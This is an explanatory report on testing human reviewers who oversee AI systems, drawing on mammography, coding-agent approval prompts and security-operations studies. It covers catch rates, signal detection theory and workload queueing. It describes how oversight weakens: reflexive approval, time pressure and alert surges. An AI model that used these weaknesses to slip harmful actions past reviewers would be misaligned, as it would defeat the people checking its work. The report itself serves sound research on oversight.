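# Testing human reviewers of AI under the conditions they will work in

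## What reviewers of AI do and how their performance is measured

In human review of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces or proposes, to stop mistakes before they do harm. Hospitals, software companies and public agencies use it because developers cannot foresee every mistake their AI systems will make. Some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Review is also common where no law requires it. A survey by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% of 86 deployed AI agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation. (An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools.) How much protection review gives depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewers catch in ordinary work. Organisations often estimate this from a test, but the test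 conditions often differ from those of the work.

Researchers usually discuss review as part of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Some oversight happens over weeks, such as when a developer notices that a system's accuracy is drifting and retrains it, but reviewers work in real time, on one output or action after another.

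Appointing a human reviewer does not guarantee effective oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that human operators will inevitably notice anomalies. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which a fatigued person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. A short skills test mostly measures knowledge, while fatigue and motivation depend heavily on working conditions.

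### Three reviewing jobs

In breast cancer screening in Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 119 radiologists who could choose to read with an AI system. The software tags the least suspicious examinations as normal. It also has a "safety net". If a radiologist judges an examination unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspect region. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert. Among the 461,818 women in the study, 6.2 per 1,000 turned out to have breast cancer. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 99 seconds for those in the safety net.

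Some software developers review a coding agent's actions before it takes them. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer for approval before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, often in the middle of a project. Reviewing only the finished product would be too late for some actions, because an agent can take irreversible ones along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that checking final outputs does not reliably catch an agent's errors. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on several plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

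The third job is that of an analyst in a security operations centre, which watches an organisation's networks for attacks. During the fourteen-month field study in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts at a large university reviewed alerts, gathered evidence from logs and security tools, decided whether the activity was harmless or needed escalation, and wrote up the result. AI systems can raise such alerts or sort them before an analyst sees them. *CORTEX* (2025) describes tools that close harmless alerts on their own and escalate the critical ones. If such a tool closes the alert for a real attack, the analyst never sees it and cannot correct the mistake.

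All three reviewers see mostly acceptable cases and have to pick out the few bad ones, which they should stop. For the developer, a bad case is a harmful command. For the radiologist, it is a wrong reading by the AI, most seriously a cancer that the software has tagged as normal. In the alert queue, it is a real attack that the analyst should not clear.

### Counting catches and misses

In an invented example, 5 reviewers check 1,200 actions a day proposed by a company's AI agents, such as sending a payment or changing a customer's record. No action takes effect until a reviewer approves it. Six of the 1,200 (0.5%) are harmful, so each reviewer handles 240 actions a day, of which an average of 1.2 are harmful. Suppose ten working days go as follows.

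| | Reviewers stop it | Reviewers approve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Acceptable action | 239 | 11,701 | 11,940 |
| Total | 281 | 11,719 | 12,000 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The catch rate is the share of bad cases that reviewers stop: 42 of 60, or 70%. Other names for it are hit rate and, in medicine, sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that reviewers wrongly stop: 239 of 11,940, or 2%.
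- Prevalence is the share of all reviewed cases that are bad: 60 of 12,000, or 0.5%.

When harmful actions are rare, many stops are wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low. Only 42 of the 281 stopped actions were harmful, so about six stops in seven were mistakes. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to performance, because a reviewer who approved everything without looking would have scored 99.5%, higher than the desk's 97.9%.

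Reviewers' own impressions cannot replace the count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks rather than producing evidence that would diagnose the fault.

### Why an approval rate does not give the catch rate

The bottom row of the table is the only part that an organisation gets for free. Its logs record how many actions the reviewers approved and how many they stopped, and the share stopped is the override rate. The two rows above require somebody to know which actions were harmful. The quantities are related like this:

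override rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

That is one equation with three unknowns on its right-hand side. Suppose the desk stops 36 of its 1,200 actions one day, an override rate of 3%, and a supervisor re-examines the 36 and finds that 3 were harmful. The catch rate was 100% if the agents proposed 3 harmful actions that day, 50% if they proposed 6, and 10% if they proposed 30. The log is identical in all three cases because the harmful actions that got through are unlabelled among the 1,164 approvals. Calculating the catch rate therefore requires both the prevalence and the supervisor's re-examination. Without the re-examination, if 6 actions were harmful, the reviewers could have caught all 6 or none.

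Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic reads this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for that, since perfect reviewers at the hypothetical desk would approve 99.5%. Anthropic has better evidence from a test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Because the experimenters knew which prompt was dangerous, they could count how many testers failed to refuse it.

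The German screening study has the same gap in its live data. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, or 52%. These numbers are not enough to determine how many cancers the rejected alerts had flagged.

An override rate becomes informative when bad cases are common. If 30% of cases were bad and reviewers stopped only 3% of all cases, they caught at most a tenth of the bad ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, describes the extreme case, in which an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing at all.

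### Discrimination and threshold

Two reviewers with different catch rates may be equally good at telling bad cases from acceptable ones if one of them is readier to stop a case. Signal detection theory, a model that psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, separates this readiness from the ability to tell cases apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to analyse how people oversee AI.

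In this model, each case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful cases look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent, and some innocent cases look alarming. Discrimination is how well these impressions separate harmful cases from innocent ones. The threshold is how suspicious a case must look before the reviewer stops it. Better evidence or more skill can improve discrimination. Fear of blame for a missed error, or irritation at wrong stops, can move the threshold without changing discrimination.

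In the standard version both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Discrimination is then d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −2.05 for 2%. When c is zero, the reviewer leans neither way. A reviewer with a positive c wants strong evidence before stopping a case, while one with a negative c will stop a case on little suspicion. Some writers call d′ "sensitivity", which readers may confuse with the medical term for the catch rate.

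At the invented desk, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is about 2.6 and c is about 0.76. If discrimination stays the same and only the threshold moves, the model gives these results over the same ten days:

| Threshold (c) | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped, of 60 | Acceptable actions stopped, of 11,940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 5% | 82% | 49 | 597 |
| 0.76 | 2% | 70% | 42 | 239 |
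| 1.29 | 0.5% | 50% | 30 | 60 |

A manager could move the desk from the middle row to the top one by telling it to be stricter. The desk would then catch 7 more harmful actions and wrongly stop 358 more, without its reviewers getting any better at recognising harm.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows how percentage correct can mislead. In a hypothetical memory test, one person correctly recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly accepts 16% of new ones, while another recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a d′ of 2, meaning they are equally good at telling old faces from new. Wixted also points out that a test must contain both kinds of case. Someone who says yes to every face scores perfectly on a test of only old faces, and a reviewer who stopped everything would do just as well on a test of only bad cases.

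Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in people who used AI advice. They had 290 participants judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Some participants received a recommendation, some received only tools for exploring the evidence, and a control group had no help. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence before declaring a theme present, while those with only the exploration tools stayed close to the control group. Participants who knew more about the task had higher d′ but were no less prone to the shift. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI's error, so the result applies to reviewers only by analogy.

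Calculating a reviewer's discrimination and threshold requires a false-alarm rate as well as a catch rate. Anthropic reported that its testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, but not how often they refused safe commands. The testers may therefore have been poor at telling safe commands from unsafe ones, had a very high threshold for refusing, or both.

The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, which happens easily in a test with few bad cases. Wixted describes the usual fix, which is to treat 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5 out of 25, or 98%. Real data also often violate the assumption that the curves are equally wide. In that case d′ is only an approximation, and the area under a curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate is often safer because it relies on fewer assumptions.

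### Laboratory tests, simulations and live work

A laboratory test gives people a simplified task under controlled conditions, and the experimenter already knows the correct answers. Benk and Miller's test, for example, used word puzzles over 20 trials and took participants a median of 35 minutes. Faas and colleagues' oversight task is closer to real work, since participants with expertise in the subject spent 20 minutes checking an AI's marking of 82 student answers.

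A simulation imitates the job's cases, tools and pressures, but the decisions have no real consequences. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians from six hospital systems watched video scenarios of trauma patients, some with an AI display, and had 30 seconds to make their decisions while a clock counted down. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands was also a simulation, since the testers handled permission prompts in an environment built for the study. Live work is the job itself, with real consequences, and the correct answer for each case is often learned late or never.

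Laboratory and simulation tests commonly differ from the job in eight respects. These differences can make a test overstate or understate how well reviewers perform at work.

- Bad cases make up a much larger share of the test than of the job.
- The reviewer has more time for each case in the test, or sometimes less.
- The test lasts minutes or an hour, and the job fills a shift.
- During the test the reviewer has no other duties.
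- The test designers chose or invented the AI's errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own.
- The reviewer has just met the AI, and has not spent months watching it be right.
- The participants are volunteers or paid online workers, and trained staff do the job.
- The participants know that somebody is testing them.

The problems reviewers look for can be far rarer at work than in tests. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which 32% of the security alerts were true alarms. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined four years of alerts at a real security operations centre with a staff of nine. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were linked to a successful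 attack. A rule engine raised those alerts, and automatic blocking handled some of them from 2020 on, so the rate among the alerts that any one analyst reviewed may have been different.

The AI in a test may also be simulated, as it was in about a third of the experiments on reliance that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews. Participants may know only part of what a test is about. Anthropic's testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands.

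## How closely test results have matched results at work

Breast screening provides some of the most direct evidence on how closely test results match results at work. Clinics keep the mammograms and a record of each radiologist's decision, and biopsies and later screening rounds show which women had cancer. Researchers can give radiologists the same images again as a test and compare the two sets of decisions. Most studies of this kind measured how well radiologists find cancers, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes, but in both jobs people look for a few bad cases among many acceptable ones.

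A radiologist who sees something suspicious "recalls" the woman for further tests, which corresponds to a reviewer stopping a case. Medical papers report sensitivity, which is the catch rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

### Two studies with opposite results

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists rate mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist read some images that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had read there. Both sets contained a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035). They also differed less from one another in the clinic.

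Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that readers scored higher in the test than at work. Ten expert readers in New South Wales, Australia, were each tested on a separate set of 200 examinations from their own past work. Each set was meant to contain 10 cancers that the reader had caught, 10 that the reader had missed and colleagues had caught, 20 false alarms and 160 examinations that the reader had rightly passed. Five of the readers took the test twice, at least four months apart, once in their own clinic and once in a laboratory that resembled it. The other five took it only in the laboratory, and without the women's earlier mammograms, which radiologists normally use for comparison.

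Readers also disagree with themselves from one day to the next. To measure how much, the researchers had five more experts read one of the sets twice under identical conditions and scored agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| What Soh and colleagues compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinic decisions and a test in the clinic, with earlier images | 0.72 |
| Clinic decisions and a test in the laboratory, with earlier images | 0.73 |
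| Clinic decisions and a test in the laboratory, without earlier images | 0.69 |
| Two identical tests in the laboratory | 0.77 |

With the earlier images, test decisions matched clinic decisions almost as closely as one test matched another. But the readers' median score for overall accuracy was higher in all three test conditions than in the clinic. The difference was statistically significant in only 4 of the 15 individual comparisons. It seemed to come from a higher catch rate, since specificity hardly changed, but the increase in the catch rate was not significant by itself.

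### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that the radiologists had different information in the clinic than in the test. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, only in the clinic. This explanation is doubtful, because later field studies found that the software did not make radiologists more accurate. It is more convincing for an older comparison by Rutter and Taplin, because the radiologists had ultrasound and magnified images only in the clinic, and those images contain evidence that the mammogram lacks.

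Test results also depend on whether readers can see earlier mammograms. In a study that Imaging Technology News describes, 12 experienced radiologists read 160 mammograms significantly better when they could see the earlier ones, which could cut unnecessary recalls by up to 44%. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* (2025) notes that most research has found fewer false alarms and no change in the rate at which readers catch cancers. A test that leaves out earlier mammograms would therefore mainly overstate false alarms. The drop from 0.73 to 0.69 in the Australian study fits this, although different readers produced the two figures.

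A recall in a test also has no consequences, whereas in a clinic it worries the woman and gives colleagues more work, and the screening service may limit recalls. Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, gave five experienced breast radiologists 200 cases, 20 of them cancers. Without a limit, the radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the cases, while the Australian target for a first screening is 10%. In a later session with recalls capped at 10%, the median catch rate fell from 80% to 55% and the median false-alarm rate from 19% to 5%.

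Those medians give a discrimination (d′) of about 1.7 without the cap and 1.8 with it, while the threshold (c) rises from about 0 to about 0.8. On these figures, the radiologists remained about as good at telling cancers from normal cases, but the cap made them demand more evidence before recalling anyone. Norsuddin and colleagues report a smaller area under the curve with the cap. However, the radiologists gave confidence scores only to the cases they recalled, so the cap may have lowered that figure even if their discrimination did not change.

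If reviewers flag cases more readily when their decisions have no consequences, they will catch more problems and raise more false alarms in a test than at work. Soh and colleagues considered this explanation for their higher test scores but found that it did not fit, because the extra false alarms would have lowered specificity in the test, and specificity did not fall. They could not rule out effects from the artificial setting, the extra scrutiny or the larger share of cancers.

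The choice of cases could also explain the Australian result. Half the cancers in a full set were ones the reader had missed in the clinic, so the reader's clinic catch rate on that set was always 50%. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of catching any given cancer, and researchers pick 10 cancers the reader caught and 10 the reader missed. On a second reading, the reader should catch about 16 of the 20, or 80%, without having improved. Real cancers vary in difficulty, so the rise would be smaller, but a reader who normally catches most cancers should still score above 50%. The five experts who read one of these sets twice caught a median of 70% of its cancers both times.

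Where readers take the test seems to matter little. In the Australian study, agreement was almost the same whether they took it in their clinic or in the laboratory. *Radiologist Self-training* (2022) compared 562 readings of standard test sets by 335 Australian radiologists and found no overall difference in performance between those tested at a workshop and those tested at their workplace.

### Computer-aided detection in tests and in practice

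Organisations adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), an older generation of software than the AI now used in German screening, on the strength of tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, and in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased what it paid for CAD readings, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

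Early support came from studies of how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, and from reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of images with and without its help. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases. In 31 of them, the woman had been diagnosed with cancer after a screening that radiologists had judged normal. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it, but with CAD they also recalled women without cancer more often, 23.9% of the time instead of 16.9%. The formula gives a d′ of about 0.5 in both conditions. On these figures, the radiologists caught more cancers because they recalled women more readily, which they could have done without the software.

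Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied computer-aided detection (CAD) in practice, among 222,135 women who had mammograms at 43 American sites between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the sites adopted CAD during that time. Specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician, or 30 more false recalls for every 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. Sensitivity rose, but not significantly. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that overall accuracy was significantly lower with CAD.

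These were early years, and the radiologists might have needed more time to learn the software. Lehman and colleagues tested that possibility on 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

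The most worrying result came from the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. The paper urges caution about this comparison because it comes from a subgroup, and mammograms were not assigned to CAD at random. A reader study reported in Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* suggests how CAD might do harm. Radiologists caught about 83% of the cancers that CAD marked, whether or not they used it. Among visible cancers that it left unmarked, they caught 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. They may have treated a missing mark as reassurance.

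Radiologists also used the tool differently at work. *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) in the Laboratory and the Clinical Environment* (2005), a conference abstract, reported that the benefit was much more noticeable in the laboratory than in the clinic, where most radiologists did not use CAD as its designers had intended. Some studies required radiologists to record their own decision before looking at the marks, which is easier to enforce in a study than in a busy clinic.

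CAD did better when it was compared with a second reader. In a randomized British trial of 31,057 women, one reader using CAD performed comparably to two readers, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). The American findings compared one reader using CAD with one reader working alone, so the two results do not conflict.

Current AI has done better in clinical use so far. In randomised trials and the German study of 461,818 women, radiologists who used it detected at least as many cancers as those who did not.

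### What a test result can predict

The gap between test results and results at work varies in size and direction. The American radiologists did worse in the test than at work, and the Australian readers did somewhat better. No standard correction, such as taking ten points off every test score, would have worked for both groups, so an organisation has to measure its own gap.

The invented desk could do this by showing reviewers actions they had decided on several months earlier and comparing their catch rate in the test with their catch rate at work. It should include every harmful action from a period, or a random sample of them, to avoid the Australian problem of equal numbers caught and missed. It would also need to find the harmful actions its reviewers had approved. Even then, a catch rate of 70% on 60 harmful actions has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the desk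 would need several months of cases to detect a modest gap.

How much the gap between test results and results at work matters depends on whether the organisation wants to predict its reviewers' average performance, rank individual reviewers, or choose between two designs for the review, such as working with or without a software aid. In mammography, tests have been best at estimating a group's average on a given set of cases and worst at ranking individuals.

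In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (2017), Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues gave 83 American radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared the results with how radiologists had judged the same mammograms in the clinic. Average sensitivity on the five sets was 72% to 83% in the test and 73% to 83% in the clinic. Specificity matched less well, at 62% to 69% in the test and 47% to 62% in the clinic, so the test produced fewer false alarms. Different radiologists had made most of the clinic decisions. The researchers also suspect that digitising the old films made both cancers and harmless features harder to see.

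That match holds only for the same cases. Across all their ordinary work, the radiologists averaged 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, compared with 69% and 74% on the test sets. The organisers had chosen difficult cases for the test sets, and they also marked a reader wrong for not recalling a woman without cancer if experts would have recalled her. A test can therefore predict a group's catch rate at work only if its cases are about as hard as those at work and are scored the same way.

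Comparing two designs should be easier, because if a test raises everybody's catch rate by ten points under both, the difference between them stays the same. The comparison goes wrong when the test conditions favour one design, as they did with CAD. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even under the most optimistic assumptions about the software, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer. In an enriched test, a much larger share of the marks is correct.

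Suppose the desk tries software that flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of acceptable ones. In a test where 30 of 100 actions are harmful, it flags 27 harmful actions and 3 or 4 acceptable ones, so nearly nine in ten flags are correct. On an ordinary day at the desk, it flags 5 or 6 harmful actions and about 60 acceptable ones, so only about one in twelve is correct. Reviewers who found the flags useful in the test might soon ignore them at work.

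**Individual reviewers.** Miglioretti and colleagues also checked whether the radiologists who did best on the test did best in the clinic. Across all the test sets, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, neither significantly different from zero. For sensitivity, it was 0.46 on sets with only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, and close to zero on sets with 30. Nearly everyone catches obvious cancers, so they do not separate good readers from poor ones. The researchers were less sure why having fewer cancers helped. Earlier studies disagree on whether tests can rank readers by sensitivity or by specificity. Rutter and Taplin found a moderate correlation for specificity and none for sensitivity, while a 2015 study by Soh and colleagues found roughly the reverse.

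The largest comparison comes from England, where mammogram readers in the national screening programme regularly take a test called PERFORMS. In *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set*, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared 452 readers' test results with their results from three years of ordinary work. The correlations were 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for recalls and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. A correlation of 0.18 means the test accounts for about 3% of the variation between readers in how many cancers they find, although Chen and colleagues call these correlations strong.

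The 56 readers whom the scheme had flagged for poor scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women at work, compared with 7.9 for the others. The difference is statistically significant (P = .002) and matters across a national programme, but it is less useful for judging one person because the groups overlap heavily. The middle half of the flagged readers found between 6.6 and 8.2 cancers per 1,000, and the middle half of the others found between 6.9 and 8.8. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at someone's work, but not a strong enough reason to remove them.

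These correlations probably understate how good the test is, because the figures from ordinary work are unreliable. A reader who met the study's minimum of 4,500 women in three years would find about 35 cancers. At that volume, chance alone would give equally skilled readers detection rates with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000. The actual standard deviation among the 452 readers was 1.55 per 1,000. Many of them read more than the minimum, which reduces the effect of chance, but even a perfect test could not have predicted their recorded detection rates closely.

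The invented desk would have the same trouble ranking its 5 reviewers from live work. Each reviewer gets about 24 harmful actions to review in 20 working days. If one reviewer's true catch rate is 80% and another's is 70%, the weaker reviewer will match or beat the stronger one in about a quarter of 20-day periods.

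## Recording the real job and calculating the workload

Before designing a test, an organisation has to record its reviewers' working conditions so that the test can copy them. Written procedures are a poor substitute because they describe how people should review, not how much time they have. The record should cover eight things.

| What to record | Where to get it | How the source can mislead |
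|---|---|---|
| Arrivals in each hour | Timestamps in the queue | A daily average hides the peaks |
| Time spent on each case | Opening and closing times, plus observation | The clock runs on through interruptions |
| Information on the screen | Saved screens from a sample of cases | Reviewers also use local knowledge and other tools |
| Other duties | Staff rotas, observation | Rotas leave out informal work |
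| Interruptions | Observation, message logs | Colleagues may interrupt less while an observer is there |
| Targets and incentives | Written targets, separate interviews with reviewers and managers | Unwritten targets may matter more, and staff may not admit to them |
| Power to stop a case | Access rights, a walk-through of a real stop | A reviewer may have the button but need a manager's consent to use it |
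| What follows a wrong stop | Complaints, reversed decisions, interviews | People remember the worst incident better than the usual one |

The last three rows are worth filling in, even though they are harder to measure than the timings, because targets and consequences can move a reviewer's threshold, as the cap on radiologists' recalls did. At the invented desk, if a stop takes ten minutes to write up and an approval takes one click, a reviewer who has fallen behind has a reason to approve.

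Logs of past decisions also need to include the reasons for them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital software, points out that staff who override an alert may be responding reasonably to a duplicate message or a known exception. A log that records only the override doesn't show whether the person was careful or tired.

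### Timing the cases

Time per case matters most for the workload, but logged times are often inaccurate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study of a university security operations centre, recorded how long analysts took to close 108 tickets with the help of an AI assistant. The times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days, with a median of 11.5 minutes. The clock kept running when an analyst turned to another alert or went home, so the longest times greatly overstate the time spent working on a ticket.

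No system recorded when analysts began work on tickets they handled without the assistant, so the researchers had to ask how long those tickets took. One analyst estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. With the assistant, the same analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket, and said the assistant saved 10 minutes a ticket. Those figures are consistent only if most of the tickets were complex or if interruptions inflated the logged times.

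Published figures have a similar defect. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of AI in security operations, notes that industry estimates vary widely and mostly measure elapsed time, not working time. It instead uses estimates from experience, such as 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, and treats them as uncertain.

The desk should therefore time a sample of its own cases, subtract the interruptions and use the mean. Suppose nine actions in ten take 2 minutes to check carefully and one in ten takes 12. The median is 2 minutes, but the mean is 3, and the total hours depend on the mean. Review times also vary widely between jobs. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating attacks, reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. The German radiologists typically needed seconds for an examination that the software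 had tagged as normal.

### Watching reviewers and asking them

Two of the researchers in the university study trained as analysts, worked regular shifts and learned things that the logs did not contain. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting, and only a small fraction of it making judgments. A test that gave analysts the assembled evidence would measure their judgment but leave out most of the work.

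They also found that analysts used knowledge that did not appear on their screens. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which raised an alert when a device appeared to be using a particular kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students on a university network often set up such tunnels. An outsider tested on the same alerts would not know that, and might do worse than the analysts even with equal care and skill.

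Interviews are quicker than working shifts, but people cannot report lapses they did not notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants sometimes deliberately handed over the checking and at other times did not notice that their oversight was inadequate. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some described actively interacting with the AI without thinking about the content of the exchange, so counting clicks or messages would not have shown who was checking properly.

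Observers should also record when other duties occur, as well as how long they take. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who would monitor cybersecurity alerts alongside the combat systems. The technician's other work is heaviest when the boat is manoeuvring often in shallow, crowded waters, which is also when a real intrusion would do the most damage. Some of the alerts concern faults that the crew cannot fix at sea, so the technician cannot act on them. Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to the technician's workload, but they have not yet tested whether conditions on the boat predict how well people review.

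### Calculating the capacity

Suppose the record shows that the desk's 1,200 actions arrive over an eight-hour day, that a careful review takes 3 minutes on average, and that each reviewer has 6 effective hours. The other 2 hours go on breaks, meetings and writing up stops. Careful review of everything needs 1,200 × 3 = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours a day. The five reviewers supply 5 × 6 = 30 hours. The time they have for each case is:

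time per case = reviewers × effective minutes ÷ cases = 5 × 360 ÷ 1,200 = 1.5 minutes

If the reviewers spent 3 minutes on each action, 600 actions would still be waiting at the end of the first day and 1,200 at the end of the second. Few organisations would tolerate that for long, so the reviewers will probably speed up. They may spend 1.5 minutes on everything, or check some actions carefully and glance at the rest. Either way, the queue would be empty by evening, and a manager who looked only at the backlog would conclude that five reviewers were enough.

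Ten reviewers would supply 60 hours, but that would be enough only if actions arrived at even intervals and every review took the same time. Utilisation is the share of the available time that the work takes up, and ten reviewers would be at 100%. A desk that plans for 80% needs 60 ÷ (6 × 0.8) = 12.5 reviewers, which means hiring 13. A desk that could tolerate long waits might plan for a higher figure.

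### Why queues grow near full utilisation

Reviewers cannot save up quiet minutes for use in busy ones. If nothing arrives for ten minutes and then eight actions arrive together, the ten minutes are lost and seven of the actions wait for a lone reviewer. At 80% utilisation a fifth of the reviewer's time is free for working off such a bunch, and at 95% only a twentieth is. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, review times vary widely around their average, and one reviewer takes the cases in order. The average wait before a review starts is then:

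average wait = review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

As utilisation nears 100%, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit. Reviewers who share one queue do better, because a case waits only when all of them are busy, but their waits climb steeply too. With 3-minute reviews the model gives these averages:

| Utilisation | One reviewer | Ten reviewers sharing a queue |
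|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 5 hours | 29 minutes |

The right-hand column is close to a desk with 13 reviewers, about 10 of whom would be reviewing at any moment. The figures describe a queue that has run at the same level for a long time. On a real day, the desk would close before the longest waits built up.

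Real arrivals are also less even than the model assumes. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a paper on forecasting security alerts, argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges that overwhelm analysts rather than from the usual volume. Suppose 240 of the desk's 1,200 actions arrive between ten and eleven in the morning, because the agents prepare the day's payments then. Reviewing those actions carefully takes 12 hours of work, and the desk has one hour to do it.

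If breaks and meetings take their usual share of that hour, a desk of 13 has the equivalent of 9.75 people reviewing, who can check 195 of the 240 actions. The other 45 wait, and the desk needs most of the next hour to catch up. The desk of five has the equivalent of 3.75 people, or 225 minutes of review for 240 actions. That is 56 seconds each, before allowing for attention fading during a long shift. A test that gave these reviewers the daily average of 1.5 minutes per action would give them more time than they have in the hour when a fifth of their cases arrive.

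Keeping utilisation at 80% in the busy hour would take 20 reviewers. Moving every break and meeting out of that hour would be cheaper, but 13 reviewers would still be at 92%. The remaining option is to send reviewers fewer cases.

### What time pressure does to accuracy

The desk's reviewers have half the time that careful review needs, and during the busy hour they have less than a third of what it needs. It is hard to establish how much this lowers their catch rate, because the evidence is mixed and much of it measures something other than caught errors.

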